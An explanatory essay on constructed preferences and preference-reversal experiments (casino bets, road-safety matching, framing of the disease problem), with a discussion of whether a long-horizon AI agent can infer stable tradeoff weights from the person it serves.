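# Constructed preferences and whether an AI agent can infer one stable set of values from the person it serves

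## What an agent would need to learn about a person's tradeoffs

A constructed preference is one that a person works out when a question or choice comes up, rather than one they already hold and recall. The idea comes from psychology, where *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) drew on two decades of experiments to argue that asking often creates the preference it seems to uncover. The older assumption, common in economics, is that people already have a ranking of options, and that choices, prices and survey answers are different ways to measure it.

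The disagreement now matters in practice because people hand decisions to AI agents, which take actions for someone as well as answer questions. The person an agent acts for is its principal. Many of the jobs are single errands. In November 2026, CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* described an executive coach whose agent returned online purchases and got back $250. Newer products are designed to do more. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that turns a long-term goal into a plan, keeps working after the person closes the app, and acts on details the person mentioned only once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) opened a research preview of a similarly proactive agent. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out that such agents must also work between requests, choosing what to advance and when to interrupt. Here, a long-horizon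 agent means one that pursues a person's open-ended aims over weeks, months or years with few instructions.

An agent serving a person has to give up some of one good to get another, so it needs to know the person's tradeoff weights. These are how much of one good the person would give up for a unit of another, such as how many dollars for an hour. If the same weights hold across domains of life, ways of asking and time, the person has a global value structure. Whether people have one is an open question.

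### Preferences and the additive value model

A preference, in the technical sense, ranks options. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked, which is different from indifference. Adding $100 to one salary would settle the choice for someone indifferent between two jobs, but probably not for someone who cannot rank a job near an ailing parent against a better one abroad.

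Theories of rational choice also require what Slovic calls invariance. Description invariance means that a person ranks the options the same way under equivalent descriptions. Procedure invariance means that the ranking also stays the same under equivalent ways of eliciting it, such as having the person choose, name a price, give a rating, or adjust one option until it matches another. Weight has this property, since a pan balance and a sliding scale put two stones in the same order. If a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other (a preference reversal), procedure invariance has failed, and no single utility function can represent both answers.

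Decision analysts usually write tradeoffs as a sum. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe this additive value model as the most common one in their field:

V(x) = w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2) + ... + wn·vn(xn)

Here x is an option, such as a particular flight, and x1 to xn are its scores on n attributes, such as fare and duration. Each vi converts a score into a value, say from 0 for the worst level in the range to 1 for the best. Each wi is the weight on that attribute, and the weights add up to 1. The best option has the highest V. The form assumes that a better score on one attribute adds the same value whatever the other scores are, so saving an hour adds as much value on a cheap trip as on an expensive one.

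The weights look like statements of importance, but a weight means nothing until someone states the range from worst to best. Take a set of flights whose fares differ by up to $300 and whose durations differ by up to 10 hours, with straight lines for both value functions. Put 0.6 on fare and 0.4 on duration. Each dollar saved adds 0.6/300 = 0.002 to V, and each hour saved adds 0.4/10 = 0.04, so an hour is worth 0.04/0.002 = $20. Now let the fares differ by only $60 and keep the weights. A dollar adds 0.01 and the same hour is worth $4, although nothing about the traveler has changed. To hold the hour at $20, the weight on fare would have to drop to about 0.23. In general:

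price of an hour = (weight on time ÷ range in hours) ÷ (weight on money ÷ range in dollars)

That ratio is the tradeoff weight an agent needs. The w's alone do not supply it.

For this reason, Parnell and Trainor reject the question "how much do you prefer this attribute to that one?" as poorly defined. They recommend swing weights, which the analyst finds by asking the person to compare the improvement from worst to best on one attribute with the improvement from worst to best on another.

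Ignoring the range of values among the options can produce silly decisions. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) works through a choice among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. When the analyst stretches each attribute's range to fill a scale of 0 to 10, the cheapest car wins easily, though it saves at most $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. Adjusting fully for the range cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins.

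People do not adjust fully. Monat collects studies that score the adjustment from 0 (none) to 1 (all that the theory requires), and two of them have a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995) found that direct ratings of importance ignored the range. Swing weights did better in the same experiments, scoring 0.62 by Monat's account, but even that much adjustment leaves the cheapest car narrowly ahead in the car example. So a principal who tells an agent that family matters more than money has given it very little information, and not enough to settle whether to spend $400 to reach a birthday party two hours earlier.

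### One person, two prices for an hour

In an invented example, a person booking a trip declines to pay $60 more for a direct flight that saves 3 hours, so an hour seems worth less than $20 to them. The same person pays $80 for cleaning that frees 2 hours, so an hour seems worth at least $40. An agent with access to the person's email and bank account would see both choices, but a model with one attribute for hours and one for dollars cannot fit them, because it gives an hour a single dollar value.

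The person may not value all hours equally. Three extra hours of travel with a novel may be tolerable when two hours of scrubbing a bathroom are not. In that case, the person's tradeoffs may be consistent, and the agent has left out an attribute. But an analyst who adds an attribute for every choice that doesn't fit can explain any record of choices, and the result will not predict the next one.

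Or the money may come from different budgets. People often keep separate mental budgets, so spending $60 from the travel budget can hurt more than spending $80 from the household one. Slovic, citing the economist Richard Thaler, gives the example of a person with $5,600 in the bank who misplaces a $100 bill. The person can dwell on the $100 by itself or think of their total as falling from $5,600 to $5,500, which feels like little change.

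One of the choices may also have been a mistake. Perhaps the person misread the layover and would have bought the direct flight if shown the arithmetic. The remaining possibility is that the person has no single price of time and formed a new one when making each choice.

The explanations come apart at the next decision. Suppose the agent can pay $30 to spare the person an hour in a queue at a government office. If hours differ in kind, the agent has to know whether queueing is more like waiting in an airport or more like cleaning. If the budgets are separate, it matters which one the fee comes out of. If one choice was a mistake, the agent has to find out which: at less than $20 an hour it should decline, at $40 it should pay. And if no single price exists, the record of past behavior may not contain the answer, and asking will partly create it. (If the hours really are interchangeable,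 the pattern also costs the person time and money.)

### Four views of where the answer comes from

Slovic opens with a 1990 passage by Amos Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a different view of values.

On the first umpire's view, people have values the way they have a body temperature, and they report those values with some error. The person in the example might have a true price of $30 an hour, which one choice understated and the other overstated. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes a similar position as an article of faith among researchers. They assume that careful questioning brings out a person's underlying values and that the questions themselves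 are neutral.

One view is that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. If so, neither purchase was a mistake, and the hours or the dollars must really have differed between the two.

On the last umpire's view, people commonly construct their values as they answer. The booking page's column of fares may have drawn attention to price, and the dirty kitchen to the lost Saturday. Tversky and Thaler hold this view, and so does Slovic, with a limit that matters for agents. He applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, not to routine choices such as someone's usual brand of printer paper. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people with many goals that can't be measured on a common scale may have nothing to maximize, so their preferences only partly rank the options.

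On a mixed view, people hold stable general values but no stable exchange rates between them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people must build specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues are available, which may be helpful or manipulative. The person in the example would steadily care about both thrift and free time, but neither value would determine a dollar figure. The studies of attribute ranges give this view some support. Monat reports that Stewart and Ely found in 1984 that people barely adjusted their weights, and suspected that the weights expressed general attitudes toward the criteria rather than specific tradeoffs among them.

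The views predict different results on five tests.

| Test | Report with error | Direct knowledge | Construction | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to the way of asking | Answers differ, but correcting each method's bias recovers one ordering | One ordering throughout | The ordering shifts with method and wording, and no correction recovers a common one | Broad priorities hold, dollar rates shift |
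| Stability over time | Answers scatter around a fixed average | The same answer until tastes or circumstances change | Answers repeat when the question and setting repeat, and otherwise drift | Priorities last, rates drift |
| Generality across domains | One price of an hour, after allowing for error | One price of an hour | Prices in one domain are a poor guide to another | The same things matter everywhere, at different prices |
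| Convergence after reflection | Different starting questions lead to the same answer | Nothing to converge, since the answers already agree | Answers become firmer, but the starting question affects where they settle | Agreement on what matters, less on how much |
| Predictability by an outside model | Improves with data up to a limit set by noise, and carries over to new domains | Near perfect, and carries over | Good while the way of asking stays fixed | Good on direction in new domains, good on amounts only in familiar ones |

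Whether a preference is general is partly separate from the umpires' dispute. A person could be completely certain that avoiding an hour of cleaning is worth $40 and avoiding an hour in an airport is worth $15. These would be local preferences, each holding in its own domain without having to carry over to another. So the first two views predict a single price of time only if we also assume that hours and dollars are interchangeable across domains. An agent could serve someone with no constructed preferences and still find no global value structure.

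Accurate predictions are also easy to over-interpret. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave an AI model each participant's 13 choices between lotteries, and it predicted 74% of the same person's choices in a new set. This result is useful but consistent with all four views, because the new lotteries resembled the old ones and the format stayed the same. Changing the domain or the way of asking, then checking whether the model remained as accurate, would better distinguish the views.

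### From one booking to a year of delegation

Most of what an agent could learn about a person's tradeoffs matters little for a single booking. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that delegation works best when the person can state the preference in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and the stakes are low. Booking a nonstop round trip under $500 meets all three conditions, but planning a honeymoon does not, partly because people work out what they want by looking at options and thinking them over.

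A local preference is enough for the nonstop flight. The fares and durations are on the screen, so the agent knows their ranges and doesn't need to learn what an hour is worth to the traveler on a Saturday at home. The agent can still choose badly. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, but that traveler could have stated the missing preference in a sentence.

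Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general. A narrow learner learns the subgoals a person is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious one learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, and might pursue subgoals quite different from theirs for months or years if it thinks these serve what the person really wants. A year of open-ended delegation falls somewhere between the two. The agent has to make comparisons that no single booking requires, such as whether to spend the next $80 on the cleaner, a direct flight, a physiotherapist or a train ticket to see a sister.

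Learning a person's tradeoffs would be manageable if the person had a global value structure, with the same tradeoffs in every domain. Money, time, health, risk and relationships form ten pairs, but if the tradeoffs are consistent, the agent can calculate all ten rates from the dollar prices of the other four goods. It could learn those four prices wherever evidence was easy to get and use them everywhere. If rates hold only within a domain, the agent needs four for each domain, or 36 for nine domains. If the person also treats money as belonging to separate budgets, the agent could know all 36 rates and still not know which domain should get the next $80.

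Some agents are designed to collect reusable preferences in advance. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a web agent looks for missing preferences that would help with future tasks, even when it can already complete the current one. Its instructions treat stability and usefulness as independent, since a stable taste in small talk may never help with a task. They also distinguish a hard budget ceiling from an ideal price range. A ceiling is a sensible place to start because the agent can apply it without knowing how much the person would pay for a given improvement, but it does not help the agent choose among the options below it.

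The agent can also ask as it goes, so even a long delegation does not require a full set of weights. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 scenarios in nine domains of life, found that respondents preferred arrangements in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. Meta's agent checks with the person before it makes a purchase. This lets the person reject a bad purchase, but it does not show them the options the agent never brought forward.

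If the construction view or the mixed view is right, asking people about their preferences can also shape those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system which helps people form preferences becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is trying to satisfy. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is more hopeful that guided reflection can turn latent values into concrete preferences, and builds that reflection into a dialogue with a language model. Doctors faced the same difficulty earlier. Slovic recounts an argument by the philosopher MacLean that a physician who informs a patient and lays out the options is helping to construct the patient's preference. MacLean held that the physician should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple guidelines for how.

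## Experiments that ask for the same preference in different ways

One way to test whether people already have a ranking is to ask for it twice, using two methods that should agree. Psychologists started with gambles, because a few probabilities and amounts of money describe a gamble completely. In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing when they rated how attractive a gamble was or chose between two, but mainly on the dollar amounts when they named a price.

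If people's preferences depend on how they are asked, a researcher should be able to design two bets that draw contradictory answers from the same person. One bet offers a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. People should tend to choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic confirmed this in 1971, then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

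### The casino bets

Slovic gives a typical pair from the casino study, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips ($2.25) on average. Each player chose one bet and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they asked more for the long shot. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87%, so a player's choice barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

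This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but prices it at 9 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter can sell the player the long shot for 15 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 9. The player has then lost 6 chips and holds no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that they could take money from people this way, without anyone playing a gamble, as long as those people stuck to their answers, which some did.

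### Attempts to make the reversals go away

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals were irrelevant to economics. They listed thirteen objections to the earlier studies and designed their experiments around them. Participants might not have cared enough, so Grether and Plott added special incentives. Some might have been indifferent and picked at random, so the new version let them say they were indifferent. Others might have named high selling prices because people do that when they bargain. Participants might also have behaved peculiarly because psychologists ran the studies, so this time economists ran them. Grether and Plott were surprised to find that participants still reversed their preferences.

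Reversals remained in three further experiments by other economists. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat. Knez and Smith let participants trade the bets.

Slovic reports that two later experiments, Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994), eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So reversals are not a fixed feature of how people value things. Participants may have learned what they had wanted all along, as economists who favor the discovered preference hypothesis would say, or they may have learned to give consistent answers because inconsistent ones cost them money.

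Either way, those markets gave participants many rounds of the same small choice with quick results, which most important decisions don't offer. Someone ordering groceries every week gets a weak version of this, but someone choosing a surgical treatment or a house does not, and those are the decisions where a person might most want help working out a tradeoff.

### Circular preferences or mismatched methods

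A preference reversal could occur because the person's preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, or because the price they state for a bet is not worth the same to them as the bet itself, which violates procedure invariance.

Some notation makes the problem clearer. Call the safer bet H (for high probability) and the long shot L, and call their stated prices C(H) and C(L). In a reversal, the person prefers H to L, but C(L) is larger than C(H). If pricing and choosing were equivalent, the person would be indifferent between each bet and its price. Writing ~ for indifference and > for preference, that gives:

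C(H) ~ H > L ~ C(L) > C(H)

The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, so the person would prefer C(H) to itself. One of the links must be wrong, but the two original answers don't show which.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell whether a reversal comes from pricing or from circular choices. They asked participants to choose between each bet and a sure amount of money, X, then looked at the reversals in which X fell between the two stated prices. Suppose X is $13. Someone prefers a safer bet with an 81% chance of $16 to a long shot with a 19% chance of $56, but prices the safer bet at $11 and the long shot at $15. If they take $13 over the long shot, they priced the long shot too high, judging by their own choices. If they take the long shot over $13, and $13 over the safer bet, their choices go in a circle, and pricing didn't cause the reversal.

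There are four possible patterns:

| Long shot or X? | Safer bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Circular choices | About 10% |
| X | X | Long shot overpriced | Nearly two-thirds |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced | Under 10% |
| X | Safer bet | Both bets mispriced | The remainder |

The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40% and 50%. About 10% of them involved circular choices, and the rest were failures of procedure invariance. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in 1990 with a somewhat different method.

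Loomes and Sugden, and separately Fishburn, had tried to rescue the economic theory by giving up transitivity, but circular preferences could explain only a small part of what Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman observed. People's choices could mostly be ranked consistently. An AI model fitted only to a person's choices might therefore produce a consistent ranking, while a model fitted only to the prices they give might produce an equally consistent one with different options at the top.

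### Why prices favor the long shot

The usual explanation for the overpricing is compatibility. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky hypothesize in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the form of the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more when people set prices than when they choose. Translating a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, and being asked for a dollar amount may also draw attention to the dollar amounts shown.

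The hypothesis predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues tested this by giving 248 University of Oregon students six pairs of bets. Three pairs had cash prizes and three had other prizes. For example, one pair offered an 89% chance of a one-week pass to every movie theater in town or a 33% chance of a one-month pass. The reversal rate was 41% with cash prizes and 24% with the others.

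The breakdown fits the hypothesis well. Students chose the safer bet at about the same rate for cash prizes (63%) and non-cash prizes (66%), but they priced it higher than the other bet in 33% of cases for cash prizes and 54% for non-cash prizes. A quarter of the answers for non-cash prizes were still reversals. The hypothesis does not imply that the effect would disappear, because people can put a rough dollar figure on a movie pass.

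The effect also occurs without gambles. In another experiment, 169 students chose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They also named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each. Across four such pairs, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. The predicted reversal, choosing the earlier payment but pricing the later one higher, made up 52% of the answers, and the opposite reversal made up 3%. Random errors should produce a more even split, though more complex models of random error can produce a lopsided one.

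These answers imply very different levels of patience. Someone with a constant discount rate of about 13.6% a year would value $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years equally. For this pair, 57% of the students chose as if their rate was higher, but only 12% set prices as if it was. An agent deciding how much of someone's income to save could conclude that the person is patient or impatient, depending on which question it asked.

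The extra weight people give to money seems to come more from answering in dollars than from looking at one option at a time. The researchers had 184 other students rate each payment separately from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. The ratings favored the earlier payment 76% of the time, almost exactly as often as the choices did, and reversals fell to 11%.

Anchoring probably contributes, since a person setting a price may start from the prize and adjust downward too little. But compatibility has a small effect even when nobody has to produce a number. Stanford undergraduates saw pairs of students, each with a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another, and predicted which student would do better in history. They picked the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time when asked who would get the higher grade in history, and 49% of the time when asked who would get the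 higher rank.

Schkade and Johnson used software to record how long people spent on each piece of information. In the cases that ended in a reversal, people spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. In the other cases, the share differed little between the two tasks.

### Lives and money in the road-safety problem

Compatibility explains why pricing gives money too much weight. Choice also tilts preferences, and may distort them. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, reprinted from 1988) compares choice with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. For example, a person might be asked what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a 1-in-10 chance of winning $2,500.

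Slovic had found the difference in 1975. Participants in his experiments adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until the two were equally valuable to them. In a later session they chose between the options they had matched. They tended to pick the player with the better batting average, the more important attribute, although choices between equally valued options should have split about evenly. The more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching, which is called the prominence effect.

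The best-known demonstration concerns road deaths in Israel, which the problem puts at about 600 a year. The transport ministry is considering two programs:

| | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 500 | $55 million |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million |

When respondents chose between two programs, 67% picked program X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally attractive.

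The two sets of answers can be compared by converting them to a price per casualty prevented. Program X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more casualties, which is about $614,000 for each additional casualty prevented. Anyone who chooses X is implicitly willing to pay at least that much.

Suppose the cost of X is missing and a respondent writes in $40 million. That is $28 million more than Y to prevent the same 70 casualties, or $400,000 each. At the actual cost of $55 million, this respondent should choose Y. Someone who writes in $70 million is willing to pay about $829,000 per casualty prevented and should choose X. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favored X.

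About two-thirds of the people who chose valued preventing a casualty at more than $614,000, while nearly everyone who matched valued it at less. A ministry would therefore fund X if it asked the public to choose, and Y if it asked them to match. Different people did each task, so the result does not show that any one person contradicted themselves, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

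Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that the two tasks call for different kinds of thinking. A person who is choosing can take the program that saves more lives, which is easy to defend and spares them from having to say what a life is worth. Matching does not allow this shortcut because the answer has to be a number.

Similar patterns appear in choices about safety, air quality and consumer goods. Magat, Viscusi and Huber found in 1988 that personal safety counted for more when people chose between options than when they priced them. Irwin and colleagues asked people in 1993 about cleaner air and a better computer. As they had predicted, people tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher dollar value on the computer, and 41% of respondents reversed in this way. People have nobler reasons for wanting clean air, but they are more used to thinking of a computer in terms of its price.

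### A model in which the question changes the weights

The additive value model gives each attribute one weight. A contingent weighting model represents these findings by letting the weight also depend on how the person responds, so w1 has one value for choosing and another for matching. In the road-safety problem, the weight on casualties relative to cost would be larger for choosing than for matching.

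Probability and prize multiply in a gamble, so the version for bets looks a little different. With P for the probability of winning and X now standing for the prize, a person:

- chooses the bet with the higher P × X^a
- puts the higher price on the bet with the higher P × X^b

The exponents a and b measure how much the size of the prize counts in each task. Compatibility implies that b is larger than a. Slovic and colleagues report estimates for 179 people from the 1990 experiment, and b was larger for 87% of them.

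Suppose, for example, that a person with a = 0.7 and b = 0.95 considers two bets. The safer bet is a 94% chance of $3, and the long shot is a 50% chance of $6.50. When the person chooses between them, the safer bet is worth as much as $2.75 in hand and the long shot as much as $2.41, so the person takes the safer bet. When the person prices them, the safer bet is worth $2.81 and the long shot $3.13, so the person asks more for the long shot and the preference reverses.

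Moving from choice to pricing raised the value of the safer bet by about 2% and the long shot by about 30%. The general formula is:

value in pricing ÷ value in choice = P^(1/b − 1/a)

Since b is larger than a, the exponent is negative, and the ratio grows as the probability falls. When the probability is close to 1, the two values are nearly the same. So one change in the weight on money can inflate the price of long shots while barely changing the price of safer bets, which is the pattern in the 1990 diagnosis. The model doesn't explain the occasional circular choices or the slight underpricing of safer bets.

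Slovic and colleagues then compared four methods, using 200 students and 12 pairs of bets. Each student chose between the bets, priced them, and filled in either missing probabilities or missing prizes. In half the pairs, the prizes were 25 times larger. The table gives the share of answers that favored the safer bet.

| Method | Small prizes | Large prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 71% | 80% |
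| Filling in a probability | 72% | 74% |
| Filling in a prize | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing each bet | 29% | 56% |

If procedure invariance held, the four numbers in each column would be the same. Compatibility explains the gap between filling in a probability and filling in a prize, because people give more weight to the attribute in which they answer. But if compatibility were the only influence, the number for choice should fall between those two, because choosing involves neither scale. Instead, it matched or exceeded the higher of the two. The researchers concluded that prominence also affected the results, with the chance of winning as the more important attribute, and admitted they had not expected this.

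The gap between choosing and pricing also shrank from 42 points with small prizes to 24 with large ones. So an agent that measured a method's bias on small decisions couldn't safely apply the same correction to big ones.

### Choosing between options already matched as equal

Two recent research projects applied Slovic's 1975 design to questions about medical treatment, with much larger samples. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine that their job was to divide resources between medical projects. In one dilemma, a project would treat 100 male patients, and participants wrote how many female patients another project would have to treat to be equally attractive. Later they chose between the two projects with their own number filled in.

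The first study recruited 1,007 people on Swedish university campuses, of whom 151 returned at least a month later to make the choices. Of those who did the matching, 88% valued male and female patients equally. But when people who had given equal values had to choose, 84% picked the project for women. The second study recruited 435 Americans online, who made the choices immediately after the matching, and the figures were 95% and 82%. The instructions were to choose at random if the projects seemed equally attractive, and the second study supplied a random number generator.

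In the second study's matching task, 281 people valued existing patients more than future ones, so they judged a project that helped fewer existing patients to be as good as one that helped more future patients. But when they had to choose between the two projects, 82% of them chose the one for existing patients, even though it helped fewer people.

The Swedish and American participants differed on one dilemma, a choice between a project for patients who would certainly die without treatment and one for patients who would have a 30% chance of surviving without it. The project for those facing certain death was favored by 79% of the Swedes and 46% of the Americans. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that the month between tasks may have mattered, or that the students may have been more careful than the online workers.

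Matching is also a strange task because it asks people to cancel out their preference instead of expressing it, and some participants probably misunderstood it. In the second study, 67 people gave matching answers that implied they valued adults above children, but all except one then chose to help the children. Some of them may have filled in the blank backwards. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly failed comprehension checks, and in most of the dilemmas the effect also appeared among people whose matching answers made sense.

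Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked participants to weigh cost against medical risk. In their cancer scenario, a treatment costs 1 million Swedish kronor per patient, and 1% of patients die from it. Participants wrote the cost at which a second treatment, identical except that nobody dies from it, would be equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1.2 million would be paying 200,000 kronor more per patient to remove a 1% risk of death, or 20 million kronor for each death avoided. A scenario about spinal disk herniation worked the same way, with a 2% risk of paralysis.

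Participants later chose between the treatments at the prices they had set themselves. The Swedish public took the safer treatment in 92% of choices. The researchers also recruited members of an international society for health priority setting, most of whom had worked on such decisions as researchers, policy makers or clinicians. These members took the safer treatment in 84% of choices, so professional experience did not remove the effect.

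These percentages don't measure how far people's values shift. Every choice was between options the person had declared equally good, so even a slight extra pull toward health could tip nearly everyone the same way. Persson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking how much higher the cost would have to go before people switched. They expect the increase to be substantial. Also, one of the treatments always carried no risk, and zero risk may have a special appeal that a drop from 2% to 1% would lack.

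Only 660 of the 1,217 members of the public gave a usable answer in the cancer scenario. The others did not put a higher cost on the safer treatment than on the risky one, even though the safer treatment was better in every other way. The researchers think most of these were protest answers. If so, the analysis leaves out many of the people who were least willing to trade money against deaths, and a single tradeoff weight makes the least sense for these people.

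### Weights that depend on how the attributes are listed

Decision analysts often ask people to state their weights instead of inferring them from choices or matches. *Behavioral Influences on Weight Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (Martin Weber and Katrin Borcherding, 1993) reviews the errors that can affect stated weights. One is range insensitivity. In evidence from Monat and Fischer, weights tended to change too little when the range of an attribute changed.

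Another is attribute splitting. An attribute tends to receive more weight in total when the questionnaire lists its parts separately. Take again the flights with a $300 range of fares and a 10-hour range of durations, where a traveler's weights of 0.6 on fare and 0.4 on duration made an hour worth $20. Now replace duration with two attributes, hours in the air and hours in layovers, each with a range of 5 hours. The flights are the same, so the two parts should share the old 0.4. If the traveler instead gives them 0.25 each and leaves 0.5 for the fare, an hour is worth:

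(0.25 ÷ 5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 300) = $30

A traveler who gave all three attributes equal weight would value an hour at $60. Splitting the fare into the ticket, baggage fees and seat charges would tend to bring that value back down. Whoever designs the form therefore has some influence on the answer, even without intending to.

Some of the extra weight may be legitimate. A separate line for layovers could remind the traveler of a miserable night in an airport, which would make the higher weight better informed. But the total weight also goes up when the list just spreads the traveler's attention over more lines, so we can't tell from the weights alone which happened.

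### No neutral way of asking

In the 1990 experiment, "overpricing" describes only the direction of the gap between price and choice. The same data would equally support saying that people underchoose long shots. Slovic warns against taking the word to mean that the price is mistaken, which would treat one method as correct and the others as biased versions of it.

Each of the four methods in the comparison of bets is subject to a known influence, with prominence affecting choosing and compatibility affecting pricing and both kinds of matching. Agreement between two methods does not prove that they are free of such influences. Choosing and filling in a probability gave similar results, but Slovic and colleagues attribute this to two different effects of roughly equal size that happened to shift the results in the same direction.

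Researchers using the same design have disagreed about which answer to trust. Persson and colleagues treat choice as the biased answer because it leads people to neglect what else the money could buy. Erlandsson and colleagues describe some moral preferences as hidden in matching and revealed by choice. The two teams share three members, so they probably don't disagree deeply about psychology. The matching answer looks like a considered judgment about value for money in the health study, but like the polite thing to say in the study of male and female patients. The two studies found similar percentages but differ in which answer seems easier to endorse.

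The same shifts occur when a question plainly has a true answer, so these experiments don't show that a question about preferences has none. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value and 1987 profit rank of twelve large companies, and offered $75 for the most accurate predictions of their 1987 market value. Half the students predicted it in dollars and half as a rank. Students who answered in dollars gave the 1986 dollar value about twice as much relative weight (0.64) as those who answered in ranks (0.32). On average, the dollar group put Chevron ahead of Dow Chemical, while the rank group put them in the opposite order.

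The researchers could check those answers. Dow was worth $16.9 billion and Chevron $16.2 billion, so the rank group had the order right. But nobody can look up what preventing a road casualty is worth to a respondent who would pay $400,000 by one method and more than $614,000 by another.

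## Experiments on framing, anchors and how the mind assembles a preference

Choosing, pricing and matching call for different kinds of answer, so it is perhaps unsurprising that people rely on different attributes for each. Other experiments keep the kind of answer fixed and vary the wording of the options, what else is in view, or a number the person saw a minute earlier. None of these should change a preference the person already holds, unless the change gives them new information.

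### One epidemic in two wordings

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested description invariance on students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that a disease would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and chose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

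| | Wording by lives saved (152 students) | Wording by deaths (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain program | 200 people live: 72% chose it | 400 people die: 22% chose it |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do: 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Both columns describe the same programs. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have given a different answer under the other wording.

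Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by how people measure outcomes. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each further life adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain grows with its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3, or 8.2, so the certain program wins. Apply the same curve to deaths, and 400 certain deaths cost 20 while the gamble costs 16.3, so the gamble wins. (Their full model, prospect theory, also replaces probabilities with decision weights.)

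The wording leaves room for a more charitable reading. The phrase about saving 200 people does not mention the other 400, and a student who took it to mean "at least 200" had a good reason to prefer it. But a different problem in the same paper leaves no such gap. It asked 150 students to make two decisions:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

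Most students took the sure gain (84%), most gambled on the loss (87%), and 73% did both. Together, these two choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which 3% picked, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. When 86 other students saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair.

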